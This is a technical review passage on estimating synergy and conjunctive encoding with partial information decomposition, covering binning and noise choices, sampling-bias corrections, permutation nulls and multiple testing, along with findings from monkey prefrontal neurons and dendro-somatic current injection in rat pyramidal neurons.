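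**Equal-width bins** assume that a difference of a given size matters equally everywhere in the range. The range is also a problem for rectified units, since Chelombiev and colleagues found that maximum activations could differ by a factor of 100 between layers and stages of training. Saxe and colleagues used 100 bins between the smallest and largest activations that any unit reached during training. If the largest activation is 50, the bins are 0.5 wide, so all the activations of the mostly silent unit fall into the lowest bin and its information is measured as zero instead of 0.23 bits.

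The choice of bin number can also lead to impossible estimates. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, repeated the information-plane experiments with 30, 100 and 256 bins and got markedly different results. With 30 bins, the estimates for the rectified network violated the rule that a later layer can't have more information about the class than the layer that feeds it.

**Equal-count bins** each hold the same number of samples. They adapt to any range, but they use only the order of the activations. Four such bins give $X + 1.01C$ the same decomposition as $X + 2C$, and the two would still match if the gap between the middle activations of the first were a billionth. A unit that varies between 0.5000 and 0.5001 gets as many bins as one that varies between 0 and 10.

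Binning also needs a rule for ties at zero. Because 90% of the mostly silent unit's samples are zero, nine of ten bins collapse into one and the tenth holds the positive activations, which keeps all 0.23 bits. Chelombiev and colleagues ignore repeated values when they set the bin edges. For this unit, that would put the smallest tenth of the positive activations in the same bin as the zeros and leave about 0.20 bits. Giving exact zeros their own bin and dividing only the positive activations avoids this loss.

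With **added noise**, the analyst calculates the information as if the unit's output were $Y + Z$, where $Z$ is independent, zero-mean normal noise with a stated standard deviation $\sigma$. For one unit, this takes only a numerical integral. Because there are no bin edges, the parts of the information change gradually with $\sigma$. The unit $X + 1.01C$ has practically no synergy at $\sigma = 0.001$ and almost one bit at $\sigma = 0.1$. The mostly silent unit keeps its 0.23 bits at $\sigma = 0.001$ but loses nearly all of them at $\sigma = 0.32$, which corresponds to the noise variance of 0.1 that Saxe and colleagues assumed for whole layers.

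A noise level has no meaning apart from the scale of the activations. Saxe and colleagues point out that dividing a linear unit's incoming weight by some factor and multiplying its outgoing weight by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. The same is true of a rectified unit if its bias is rescaled too. For a linear unit with weight $w$ and a standard normal input, the information with noise is

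$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{w^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, this is 3.3 bits for $w = 1$ but only 0.5 bits for $w = 0.1$, although the two networks can compute the same function. Fixed-width bins have the same weakness. Chelombiev and colleagues scaled the noise to each layer's largest activation, which helps with differences between layers but still adds too much noise to a unit whose activations are small compared with others in its layer.

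**Training with quantised activations** makes the rounding part of the network. In the main experiments of Lorenzen and colleagues, the network rounded every activation to one of 256 evenly spaced values before passing it on. Later layers therefore could not use finer differences, and the analyst did not have to choose any bins. Lorenzen and colleagues observed compression in the output layer and in the last hidden layer of a tanh network, but in none of the hidden layers of a rectified network on the original task. For the same reason, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues quantised their networks before applying a PID in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022).

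In a quantised network, small positive activations may still become zero, but then the next layer receives zero as well. If a network rounded $X + 1.01C$ to 16 levels between 0 and 2.01, the middle activations would become 0.94 and 1.07. The decomposition would treat these as different values, and the next layer could also distinguish them.

The disadvantage of quantisation is that the analyst has to train a different network. The 8-bit networks of Lorenzen and colleagues were about as accurate as ordinary ones on the twelve-bit patterns, but the 4-bit networks fitted worse. Quantisation also doesn't remove the need for data. Nothnagel and Geiger show that entropy estimates level off near $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of samples, once a layer has far more than $N$ possible states. They estimate that 10,000 samples are enough for about ten binary units. A layer of eight 8-bit units has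 about $10^{19}$ possible states. Lorenzen and colleagues could call their values for the twelve-bit patterns exact because they used all 4,096 patterns, whereas a set of digit images is only a sample of possible digits. A single 8-bit unit has 256 states, so it needs far fewer samples than a layer does, though bias correction still matters.

**Gaussian estimators** avoid bins by assuming that all the variables are jointly normal. The joint information then depends only on $R^2$, the share of the activation's variance that a weighted sum of input and context explains:

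$$I(Y;X,C) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - R^2).$$

Saxe and colleagues used this kind of calculation for linear networks with normally distributed inputs, where it is exact if some noise is assumed. It is a poor choice for detecting conjunctive encoding. The formula gives zero bits instead of one for an exclusive-or unit, where $R^2$ is 0, and infinity for $X + 1.01C$, where $R^2$ is 1. Fitting a separate normal distribution to the activations in each cell would handle the exclusive-or unit, but it fails for the mostly silent unit, which has no variance in three cells.

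Estimators based on the distance between neighbouring samples also have trouble with repeated zeros, because the distance is then zero and the estimators take its logarithm. Saxe and colleagues added $10^{-16}$ to the distances to keep the logarithm finite.

### Finding a resolution that matters to the network

For a network that already exists, added noise or equal-width bins with a separate bin for zero are the most practical options, because their resolution is a definite distance on the activation scale. The analyst can then ask whether later layers depend on differences of that size. Goldfeld and colleagues did something similar for digit classifiers with tanh units, adding noise to the hidden units during both training and use. On 10,000 test images, the average number of errors was:

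| Standard deviation of the noise | Errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 |

These networks evidently did not depend on differences much smaller than 0.1. But they were trained with the noise, and a network trained without noise may depend on finer differences.

The analyst can check this directly by rounding activations while the trained network runs, starting with very small steps and increasing the step size until the outputs change by more than a chosen tolerance. Rounding one unit at a time can mislead because other units may carry the same information, so it is worth repeating the test with the whole layer rounded together. The largest step that keeps the outputs within this tolerance is a reasonable central resolution.

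Researchers should still report the decomposition over a range around that value, for example from a tenth of the step to ten times it, and shift the bin edges several times at each width. If synergy appears at only some of these resolutions, they should report that instead of giving a single figure.

For $X + 1.01C$, whether to merge the two middle values depends on how the next layer responds to the 0.01 difference between them. If the network's outputs stay the same when activations are rounded to the nearest 0.1, merging is justified, and it is fair to report one bit of synergy. But a later unit with a weight of 500 on this one would turn the 0.01 into a difference of 5. With a suitable threshold, that unit could determine the context perfectly from this activation alone, and merging would hide information that the network uses.

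## Sample size, estimation bias and the right comparison

Information estimates are too high on average when a limited number of samples has to fill the bins at the chosen resolution, and this bias is usually largest for synergy. Even an accurate estimate needs a baseline, and comparing it with shuffled data, the usual choice, can't show that a unit is conjunctive.

### Information from chance alone

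Suppose a unit outputs 0 or 1 at random, whatever its input, and the analyst records it twice for each of two inputs. In one dataset in eight, the unit outputs 0 both times for one input and 1 both times for the other, so the estimated mutual information between input and output is a full bit. In half of the datasets, the output varies for one input but not for the other, and the estimate is 0.31 bits. In the rest, the estimate is zero. The average estimate is 0.28 bits, although the true value is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so no underestimates offset the overestimates.

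Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, point out that averaging over many neurons doesn't help, because the error has the same sign in all of them. They give an approximation for its size that holds when every possible response occurs many times. For $a$ inputs, $b$ contexts, $m$ activation bins and $N$ balanced samples, and if every bin can occur in every cell, it becomes

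$$\text{bias of } I(Y;X,C) \approx \frac{(ab-1)(m-1)}{2N\ln 2}.$$

For the input alone, $a-1$ replaces $ab-1$, and for the context alone, $b-1$ does. Synergy minus shared information equals the joint information minus the two single-variable amounts, so its bias is

$$\frac{(a-1)(b-1)(m-1)}{2N\ln 2}.$$

This holds under every definition of the parts. The factor $(a-1)(b-1)$ is also the interaction's degrees of freedom in the F test, for the same reason. Random differences between cells are rarely shared across whole rows or columns of the table, and whatever isn't shared looks like a response to combinations of input and context.

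### Simulations with a known answer

Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, measured the bias in simulations where they could calculate the true parts. The target was one of four stimuli, each combining two binary features, and the sources were the spike counts of two neurons. Each count was the sum of two random (Poisson) counts, one private to the neuron and one common to both. The researchers varied how strongly each neuron responded to each feature and how many spikes the neurons had in common, to produce pairs with mainly shared information, mainly synergy, little of either, or some of every part. They averaged 100 simulations at each sample size and subtracted the true values.

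With $S$ stimuli and $R$ bins per neuron, the full joint table has $S R^2$ entries, while the table for the stimulus and one neuron has only $S R$. The bias of the synergy grew in proportion to $S R^2/N$, and that of the shared information no faster than $S R/N$. Going from four to eight bins per neuron therefore roughly quadruples the bias of the synergy and at most doubles that of the shared information. Under BROJA, the unique and shared parts depend only on the two smaller tables, but the joint information depends on the full table, so most of its extra bias ends up in the synergy. For BROJA, this explanation rests partly on a conjecture that Lorenz and colleagues checked numerically, but they found the same pattern with $I_{\min}$ and MMI. The bias was also larger when the neurons carried little information, because their responses then spread over more entries.

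They tested three corrections:

- Quadratic extrapolation repeats the calculation on halves and quarters of the data and fits the curve $I + a/N + b/N^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are now fitted constants and $I$ is the value for unlimited data. If the estimates are 0.30 bits from all the data, 0.42 from halves and 0.66 from quarters, the fitted value of $I$ is 0.18.
- Shuffle subtraction randomly reassigns the target values to the samples, which removes all real information. The average result over 20 shuffles is an estimate of the bias, and the analyst subtracts it from the original value. This tends to subtract too much, because the bias is larger without real information.
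- The merged correction takes a weighted average of the other two estimates of the bias. Extrapolation usually leaves the synergy slightly too high and shuffling slightly too low, so their errors partly cancel. The weights depend on the measured information and come from simulations.

All three corrections worked well with more than four samples per entry of the joint table, $N > 4SR^2$, and the merged correction often worked with fewer. With 512 samples and as many stimuli as bins, the merged correction was accurate for up to six bins, slightly more than the $4SR^2$ rule allows. Uncorrected estimates were accurate only for two bins.

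The rule marks where the corrections can be trusted. Uncorrected estimates can be badly wrong well above it, as the recordings that Lorenz and colleagues reanalysed show:

| Recording | Pairs of neurons | Samples (average) | Entries in joint table | Samples per entry | Bias relative to corrected synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse auditory cortex | 6,209 | 140 | 18 | 8 | 60% |
| Mouse hippocampus | 36,158 | 870 | 48 | 18 | 200% |
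| Monkey auditory cortex | 83 | 43,092 | 1,596 | 27 | 800% |

The monkey data have the largest relative bias even though they have the most samples per entry. By the formula above, their spurious joint information is only about 0.02 bits, but the real synergy is even smaller. In both auditory datasets, synergy exceeded the shared information before correction, but after correction it no longer did. The corrected values barely changed when the researchers used half of the data.

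Lorenz and colleagues made a more direct check using a recording of magnetic fields from the human brain. They analysed activity from just before a stimulus appeared, which can't contain information about the stimulus. The uncorrected estimates still showed considerable joint information and synergy, but every correction removed both. After the stimulus appeared, the corrected synergy was too small to distinguish from zero.

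### The rule for a single unit

Applying this rule to a unit with labelled input and context is an extrapolation, because the target is the activation rather than the stimulus, and the sources are labels with different numbers of values. The argument from table sizes should still apply, but the factor of four comes from simulations of a different arrangement.

With 20 inputs, 2 contexts and 4 activation bins, the joint table has 160 entries, so the rule requires about 640 samples, or 16 per combination of input and context. Using eight bins would double the required number of samples, and using 20 contexts would multiply it by ten. At 640 samples, a unit whose activation is independent of both labels still appears to carry about 0.13 bits of information about them. Roughly half of this is synergy and nearly all the rest is unique to the input, under any definition that does not allow negative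 components. Unique input information is overestimated almost as much as synergy because the table of inputs and bins is half the size of the joint table. With only 160 samples, the spurious total would be about 0.66 bits.

Because the rule is an extrapolation, it's worth simulating an additive unit and a conjunctive unit with the planned number of samples to check whether the corrected estimates recover the known parts.

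These counts assume that samples are independent, but tokens from one document are not, because they share a subject and an author. In a language model, a unit's activation also depends on earlier tokens. If 640 tokens come from eight documents of 80 tokens each, and activations within a document have a correlation of only 0.05, the tokens estimate an average about as precisely as 129 independent tokens would. There is no equally simple conversion for information estimates, but the analyst can take a few widely spaced tokens from each of many documents, and keep each document whole when dividing the data for extrapolation.

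Shuffling has to follow the same structure. *Analyzing nested experimental designs* presents a resampling method for data with levels of this kind. If the context is the language of a document, the analyst should shuffle language labels among documents, not among tokens. With four documents in each of two languages, there are only 35 distinct ways to divide them into two groups of four, so the test can't give a p-value below about 0.03, however many tokens the documents contain.

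### Corrections for Gaussian estimators

Lorenz and colleagues recommend discrete estimators when the stimuli are discrete. Gaussian estimators, which need only a covariance matrix, are more useful when the target or the sources are whole layers or brain regions and a joint table is impractical.

For normally distributed variables, there is an exact formula for the bias of the joint information, but not for how that bias divides among the parts. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) proposed the first correction. It corrects the union information, which is the sum of the two unique parts and the shared part, and assumes that it is too high by the same percentage as the joint information.

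Suppose the true joint information is 4 bits and the true union information is 3 bits, which leaves 1 bit of synergy. If the estimates are 6 and 3.5 bits, the correction reduces both by a third. The joint information is then correct at 4 bits, but the union information falls to 2.33 bits and the synergy becomes 1.67 bits. The shared information is also 0.67 bits too high, because it equals the sum of the two single-source amounts minus the union information.

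Lorenz and colleagues argue that this usually happens, because the union information is much less biased than the joint information. In their simulations, the correction left errors as large as 30–40% of the true joint information. Venkatesh and colleagues had found that their corrected values looked unbiased in several simulated systems, but they called the method heuristic and warned that they couldn't tell how accurate it would be in new cases. Lorenz and colleagues used systems from the Venkatesh paper and measured the bias of the union information directly, so the assumption of equal percentages is hard to defend.

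Lorenz and colleagues instead propose averaging two estimates of the bias. The first comes from shuffling. The second comes from drawing new datasets from the fitted normal distribution and measuring how far their estimates exceed the true value for that distribution. This worked when there were more than $12d$ samples, where the target and both sources each have $d$ dimensions.

They applied it to fMRI recordings of people at rest, with 20 brain regions in each variable and 256 time points, just above the 240 that the rule requires. But the recordings had been filtered to keep only slow fluctuations, between 0.008 and 0.09 cycles per second. By the usual bandwidth estimate, even the whole 14-minute scan contains only about 140 independent values per region. Shuffling individual time points destroys this slow variation, so it can't measure the bias the variation causes.

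Repeating the decomposition for every shuffled or simulated dataset used to be slow, because each one required a numerical search. Sheelo, Golan and Pakman (2026), in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form*, replaced the search with a formula. Let $\Gamma_X$ be the covariance of the target that remains once the first source is known, and $\Gamma_C$ the covariance that remains once the second is known. Solving $\Gamma_C v_i = \lambda_i \Gamma_X v_i$ gives a set of directions $v_i$ and ratios $\lambda_i$, and the unique information is

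$$U_X = \tfrac12\sum_i \max(0, \log_2\lambda_i), \qquad U_C = \tfrac12\sum_i \max(0, -\log_2\lambda_i).$$

If the second source leaves four times as much variance as the first in one direction, that direction adds one bit to $U_X$.

Sheelo and colleagues applied the formula to fMRI responses of eight people to thousands of natural images. The sources were the left and right primary visual cortex, and the target was hV4, a later visual area, in one hemisphere at a time. The mean synergy fell from 73.4 to 23.6 bits for left hV4 and from 72.2 to 23.7 bits for right hV4. The whole analysis took 14.5 minutes, while the previous fastest method was projected to take 21 days.

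Most of the apparent synergy was therefore bias, but the remaining 24 bits are less certain. The three variables together had between 2,813 and 3,704 dimensions. The $12d$ rule amounts to four samples per dimension, which would require at least 11,252 images, and nobody saw more than 9,841. When the researchers shuffled the target, the corrected parts were within about one bit of zero on average. This suggests that the correction works when the data contain no real information, but Sheelo and colleagues say that it still needs validation at these sizes.

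### Three null hypotheses

A corrected synergy of 0.2 bits could come from a conjunctive unit or from an additive one. To find out which, the analyst has to compare it with data in which the unit is not conjunctive. Three comparisons are useful, and they support different claims:

| Null hypothesis | Comparison data | What a clear difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Same activations, with all labels shuffled | The activation is related to input, context or both |
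| Additive effects only | Additive predictions plus shuffled residuals, or a simulated additive unit | Input and context combine non-additively |
| Nothing learned | The same network before training | Training changed the encoding |

Shuffling all labels is the most common method. For this test alone, the analyst doesn't need to correct the bias, because the bias affects real and shuffled data alike when there is no information. Ince and colleagues note that the uncorrected estimate detects relationships more reliably than a corrected one, since corrections add variance.

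But shuffling removes the main effects along with the interaction. The sum unit, with activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2, has one bit of BROJA synergy and no interaction. After shuffling, its synergy is close to zero, so with enough data the test will always find the original synergy significant. That result is correct, since the unit does carry information about its input and context, but it doesn't show whether the unit is conjunctive. Shuffling can also hide a small interaction if the analyst compares the raw interaction variance with shuffled data, because large main effects add noise to the comparison.

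A permutation should destroy only the effect under test and keep all the others, as *Breakdown of local information processing may underlie isoflurane anesthesia effects* puts it. For an interaction, this takes four steps:

1. Fit an additive model to the activations and record each sample's residual, the difference between its activation and the model's prediction.
2. Shuffle the residuals among the samples and add them back to the predictions.
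3. Recalculate the interaction's $F$.
4. Repeat many times and count how often the new $F$ is at least as large as the original.

*Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning* constructs its comparison data in this way to test whether genes interact in their effect on a trait. The p-value is approximate because, as *A fast non-parametric test of association for multiple traits* explains, no exact permutation test exists for an interaction when main effects are present. Shuffling residuals also assumes, as the F test does, that the noise is the same in every cell of the design. For a neuron, it may be better to simulate spike counts whose means are additive and whose variance grows with the mean.

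The choice of statistic matters as much as the choice of null. For example, the noise-free gating unit has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 4, and its additive predictions are $-1$, 1, 1 and 3. Adding shuffled residuals to these predictions gives activations of $-2$ or 0 in the first cell, 0 or 2 in the next two, and 2 or 4 in the last. With many samples, this artificial additive unit has 0.81 bits of joint information and 0.50 bits of BROJA synergy, the same as the gating unit. A test based on synergy would therefore miss the gating unit's interaction, even though it is obvious in the means. The test statistic for the additive null should be the interaction instead. The synergy of the additive data is still worth reporting, because it shows how much synergy can arise without conjunctive encoding.

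For a rectified unit, the analyst must also decide whether additivity applies to the weighted sum or to the activation after rectification. The comparison above includes negative activations, which such a unit can't produce. The analyst can instead simulate additive weighted sums and then rectify them. A difference between the unit's activations and the simulated ones is evidence of an interaction that the unit's own threshold didn't create.

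Even a real interaction may not result from learning. Suppose a rectified unit in an untrained network has zero bias and random weights $w$ for the input and $v$ for the context, where the input and context are each coded as $1$ or $-1$. If $w$ is larger than $v$ and both are positive, the four activations are $w+v$, $w-v$, 0 and 0. The interaction is as large as the context effect and accounts for up to a third of the between-cell variance. The same reasoning applies to other signs and sizes, so practically every such unit is conjunctive before training. Finding an interaction in every unit of a trained network would therefore not be evidence of learning.

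To test for learning, the analyst can run the same analysis on several untrained copies of the network with different random weights and compare their distribution of interaction sizes with the trained network's. For a monkey's brain, which has no untrained version, recordings from early in learning, like those of Wójcik and colleagues, can serve a similar purpose.

### Testing thousands of units

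With a threshold of 0.05, about 500 of 10,000 additive units will appear to have an interaction. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of units, which gives 0.000005. A permutation test would need about 200,000 shuffles per unit to reach a p-value that small.

Using the most extreme result across all tests requires fewer simulated datasets. *Assessing interactions between the associations of common genetic susceptibility variants, reproductive history* tested 72 possible interactions in breast cancer risk. The researchers simulated 10,000 datasets without interactions and recorded the smallest of the 72 p-values in each. The adjusted p-value for each interaction in the real data was the share of these minima that fell below its original p-value.

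To test all the units in a network, the analyst can shuffle the residuals in the same way for every unit, record the largest $F$ across units, and repeat this many times. A unit is significant if its real $F$ exceeds 95% of these maxima. The chance of even one false positive across the network is then about 5%. Using the same shuffle for every unit preserves the correlations between their residuals, so the test accounts for them.

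This standard is strict for estimating how many units are conjunctive. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. The analyst sorts the $M$ p-values, finds the largest rank $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $0.05\,k/M$, and passes all units up to that rank. If 1,000 of 10,000 units pass, the cutoff is 0.005, and at most about 50 of them are expected to be false positives. This limit holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. When many units receive similar signals, however, false positives tend to occur in groups, so their number can vary widely between datasets.

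Neither method corrects a poorly constructed null distribution. If the shuffle removes main effects as well as interactions, additive units with high synergy will still pass a strict threshold. Gene-expression studies also run thousands of analyses of variance at once, and *Generalized shrinkage F-like statistics for testing an interaction term* stresses that the choice of permutation procedure is critical there.

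The units that pass will also tend to look more conjunctive than they are, because selection favours units where noise raised the estimate. Measuring their interaction and synergy again on separate documents or trials avoids this exaggeration. It is easy to collect so many samples from artificial networks that almost any departure from additivity becomes statistically significant. The analyst should then set a minimum interaction size in advance and count how many units exceed it in the trained networks and how many do in the untrained ones.

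## What these methods have found in recorded neurons

Most evidence about conjunctive neurons comes from monkeys performing tasks, and researchers disagree about how common these neurons are. Some studies find an interaction in only a few per cent of the neurons tested, while others describe nonlinear mixing as almost universal. Experiments that inject separate currents into two parts of one neuron give clearer results because the experimenter controls both variables, but an injected current is only loosely comparable to a task context.

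### Interaction tests in behaving monkeys

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed 237 prefrontal neurons from monkeys performing a memory task. A monkey saw one of four objects, then one of the remaining three, and had to remember both objects and their order. In one version of the task, it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In the other, it looked at the two objects in their original order. The objects can be treated as inputs and the task version as the context, which gives 24 conditions.

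An additive population could give these conditions at most eight dimensions: one for the offset from zero activity, one for the version of the task, three for the first object and three for the second. A conjunctive population could reach 24, so removing the interactions from the responses would remove up to two-thirds of the dimensions. A linear readout would lose an even larger share of the ways it could sort the 24 conditions into two responses. By Thomas Cover's counting theorem, it could produce fewer than 5% of them with eight dimensions and all of them with 24.

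Rigotti and colleagues found that the recorded activity was high-dimensional on correct trials and its dimensionality collapsed on error trials, the result cited earlier from the review by Fusi and colleagues. They also removed individual neurons' selectivity for one aspect of the task at a time, and a decoder could still identify that aspect from the population. The macaque tables show how this is possible. Neither the input-only unit nor the exclusive-or unit changes its average activation with the colour, but the two together identify it. If the input-only unit fires 8 spikes, the shape is a square, and if the exclusive-or unit also fires 8, the colour is blue.

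Dang and colleagues found much less nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal and parietal cortex of two monkeys that judged whether two squares had appeared in the same place. They tested whether a neuron's preference among nine locations changed between the first square and the second. This interaction between location and presentation order was significant in 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 of 654 parietal neurons (4.4%). The prefrontal count is well above the roughly 20 false positives expected at the 0.05 threshold, but the parietal count is below the 33 expected for that area.

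There may still be some real interactions among the parietal neurons. Their interaction $F$ averaged 0.88, compared with 1.04 in prefrontal cortex, but additive neurons should average slightly above 1. The parietal value may be this low because the monkey saw both squares on the same trial. If a neuron is unusually active throughout a trial, both of its responses rise. This adds to the variation within each condition but cancels out of the difference between the two responses, on which the interaction depends. The test would then be too strict, and fewer than 5% of additive neurons would pass it.

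Prefrontal neurons were also more selective in general, so Dang and colleagues resampled the neurons to equalise selectivity between the areas. At the prefrontal level of selectivity, 8.6% of prefrontal and 6.6% of parietal neurons had an interaction. At the parietal level, 6.2% and 4.5% did. Both differences were significant, though smaller than the original one.

Of the 35 prefrontal neurons with an interaction, 17 distinguished locations only for the second square and 6 only for the first. These neurons resemble the gating unit more than the exclusive-or unit. The interaction also grew within a session. When the squares did not match, the second one always appeared at the same reference location, which changed daily, and the monkeys' pattern of mistakes suggests that they learned this location. Between the first and last few trials at each location, the average $F$ rose from 0.99 to 1.15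 in prefrontal cortex and from 0.96 to 1.02 in parietal cortex. Both trends were stronger than in data with shuffled trial order.

Mistakes did not reduce the interaction. In prefrontal cortex, the average $F$ was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials. This is only weak evidence against the collapse that Rigotti and colleagues reported. An average of 0.95 gives no sign of an interaction even on correct trials, so errors could hardly have reduced it. Dang and colleagues make a similar point and add that they had fewer error trials to analyse.

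The context in this experiment is also unclear. The monkey had only to remember the first square, but it had to compare the second, later square with that memory. One of the paper's reviewers, whose comments the journal published, asked whether the variable stood for time or for the matching rule. The interaction shows that a neuron's preference for location depends on something that differs between the two presentations, which could be either time or the matching rule.

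### Why estimates of prevalence differ

Johnston and colleagues write that neurons in sensory, decision-making and motor areas almost always mix features nonlinearly to some degree. Tye and colleagues describe pure selectivity as the exception in most of the cortex. Dang and colleagues, by contrast, consider the role of nonlinear mixing "somewhat limited" and mention earlier work in which some versions of a task produced almost no nonlinear mixing.

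Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Tye and colleagues' statement covers any neuron that responds to several variables, including additive ones, so it is compatible with finding few interactions. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* describes cells tuned to several task variables as having nonlinear mixed selectivity, although additive neurons are tuned to several variables too. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* uses "mixed selectivity" to mean only the nonlinear kind, and reports that researchers have found the linear kind only marginally.

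The number of trials matters at least as much. Suppose an experiment has nine locations and two presentations, and a neuron's interaction variance is 5% of its variance within each condition. With six trials per condition, the minimum that Dang and colleagues accepted, the F test detects the interaction a little more than a quarter of the time. With 60, it almost always does. A count of significant neurons therefore depends on how long the experimenters could record from each one.

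Simulations can avoid this limitation. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* applied an interaction test to a simulated recurrent network of 1,000 units, over 30 simulations, and found a significant interaction in 99.9% of the units. Exact additivity is evidently rare in such a network, as expected when units apply a nonlinear function to a sum of signals. The percentage doesn't measure how large the interactions were, so it can't be compared directly with the 8.7% in monkeys.

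The share of neurons with an interaction can depend on which variables are tested, even within one set of recordings. Dang and colleagues found an interaction between location and task period (while the first square was visible or during the delay after it) in 11.5% of prefrontal and 5.7% of parietal neurons. When they tested location and whether the monkey received a reward, the share was close to the false-positive rate in both areas, although many neurons responded to the reward itself.

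Population measures can also detect interactions that are missed by counting the neurons that pass an individual test. If every neuron has a slight interaction and these interactions are diverse, the population gains dimensions even if few neurons pass. Dang and colleagues also analyzed population responses in the three principal components with the most variance, fitting one plane to the responses to the first square and another to the responses to the second. The angle between the planes averaged only 17 degrees in prefrontal cortex and 11 in parietal cortex. This is evidence against a large rearrangement of the responses, but slight interactions would probably fall outside the first three components.

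### Two currents in one neuron

In *GABAB Receptor-Mediated Regulation of Dendro-Somatic Synergy in Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons*, Schulz, Kay and colleagues (2021) worked with slices of rat brain. They placed one electrode at a neuron's cell body (soma) and another on its apical dendrite, typically about half a millimetre away, and injected a different fluctuating current through each. The current waveforms imitated responses to hind-limb stimulation in living rats. They varied the strength of each current independently, from zero to as much as 1,500 picoamperes (pA).

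To apply a PID, they divided the recordings into 120-millisecond segments, the width that gave the most joint information. They sorted the average somatic and dendritic currents into four equal-count bins each, and classified the output as no spikes, one spike, or two or more. This produced a 4 by 4 by 3 table of probabilities for each neuron. They then calculated the BROJA parts, with the two currents as sources and the spike count as the target, and corrected them for sampling bias.

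The two currents together gave an average of 0.80 bits about the spike count across 16 neurons:

| Part | Share of joint information | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to the somatic current | 49.0% | 0.39 |
| Unique to the dendritic current | 3.7% | 0.03 |
| Shared | 11.7% | 0.09 |
| Synergy | 35.6% | 0.28 |

The synergy does not depend entirely on using BROJA. In Kay and colleagues' later analysis of 15 neurons from this experiment, the joint information exceeded the sum of the two separate amounts in every neuron, so any definition without negative parts gives some synergy in all of them. Sampling bias is also unlikely to explain the synergy. With 200 independent segments, the approximation in the previous section gives a bias of about 0.065 bits for synergy minus shared information, before any correction. The measured difference, after correction, was about 0.19 bits.

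The shared information is harder to interpret because some of it may come from correlation between the inputs. The experimenters crossed the strengths of the two currents, but both currents rose and fell during each trial, so their averages in a given segment were not necessarily independent. Kay and colleagues did not try to separate the shared information due to this correlation from that produced by the neuron itself.

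### What produces the synergy

Synergy of this size could arise even if the neuron simply added the two currents. In separate recordings with steady currents, Schulz and colleagues described the firing rate $r$ with the equation

$$r = g\sqrt{I_{\text{soma}} + D\,I_{\text{dend}} - I_{\text{thr}}}$$

whenever the expression under the root is positive. Here $g$ is the overall gain, $I_{\text{thr}}$ is the threshold, and $D$ is the effect of the dendritic current relative to the somatic one. On average, $D$ was 0.48 and the threshold was 470 pA. By this equation, a somatic current of 400 pA alone is too weak to make the neuron fire, and so is a dendritic current of 400 pA, which is equivalent to 192 pA at the soma. Together they amount to 592 pA, and the neuron fires. The currents add, and the threshold creates the interaction, as in the rectified units described earlier.

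The researchers then puffed baclofen, a drug that activates a class of inhibitory receptors called GABA-B receptors, onto the apical dendrite. $D$ fell to 0.41 and the threshold rose to 590 pA. With these values, the same two currents amount to 564 pA, which is below the threshold, so the neuron stays silent. In the experiments with fluctuating currents, the share of information unique to the soma rose from 49% to 73%, and the other three parts fell. In the 15 neurons that Kay and colleagues analysed, the median synergy under BROJA fell from 39% to 21% of the joint information. Each neuron received the same combinations of currents with and without the drug, so the change can't be due to different inputs.

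The currents also appear to interact before they reach the threshold. The equation fitted the data significantly worse without baclofen than with it, which suggests that the undrugged neuron was not simply adding the currents. The researchers measured the transfer resistance, the voltage change at the soma per unit of current injected into the dendrite. It doubled for every 28.7 millivolts by which the current depolarised the dendrite, whereas in a linear neuron it would be constant. Each additional picoampere therefore had more effect on the soma when the dendritic current was stronger. In a simulated neuron, this effect disappeared when the researchers removed a type of channel that lets current leak from the dendrite at rest but closes as the voltage rises.

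Baclofen opens potassium channels in the dendrite, which increases the leak and weakens this effect. When the researchers blocked one group of these channels in five neurons, baclofen no longer reduced the synergy significantly, and the difference between the blocked and unblocked conditions was significant.

Calcium spikes had less support as an explanation for the synergy. Strong dendritic input can trigger these spikes, which are long electrical events in the dendrite that make the neuron fire a rapid burst. Many researchers have regarded them as the main way the dendrite amplifies the neuron's output. In six neurons, a drug that blocks the relevant calcium channels reduced the share of very short intervals between spikes from 21% to 9%, but had no apparent effect on the synergy. However, the analysis was poorly suited to detecting an effect because it used 120-millisecond segments, while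 the spikes in a burst are less than 15 milliseconds apart, and it put two spikes in the same category as five. The researchers expect calcium spikes to contribute to synergy on a finer time scale.

### Five definitions applied to the same neurons

Kay and colleagues decomposed the data from the 15 neurons under five definitions. The table gives the medians as percentages of the joint information, first without baclofen and then, for two of the parts, with it:

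| Definition | Unique to soma | Unique to dendrite | Shared | Synergy | Shared, baclofen | Synergy, baclofen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROJA | 49.7 | 0.7 | 11.9 | 38.6 | 5.0 | 21.1 |
| $I_{\text{dep}}$ | 51.9 | 10.3 | 5.4 | 32.2 | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| $I_{\text{ccs}}$ | 47.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 34.3 | 4.7 | 23.2 |
| $I_{\text{pm}}$ | −27.8 | −67.8 | 86.6 | 112.4 | 88.4 | 106.3 |
| $I_{\text{sx}}$ | 18.5 | −24.2 | 38.3 | 65.1 | 42.9 | 58.7 |

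BROJA, $I_{\text{dep}}$ and $I_{\text{ccs}}$ give broadly similar results. $I_{\text{pm}}$ gives more synergy than joint information, offset by large negative unique parts. Depending on the measure, the estimated synergy for a typical neuron ranges from 32% to 112% of the joint information.

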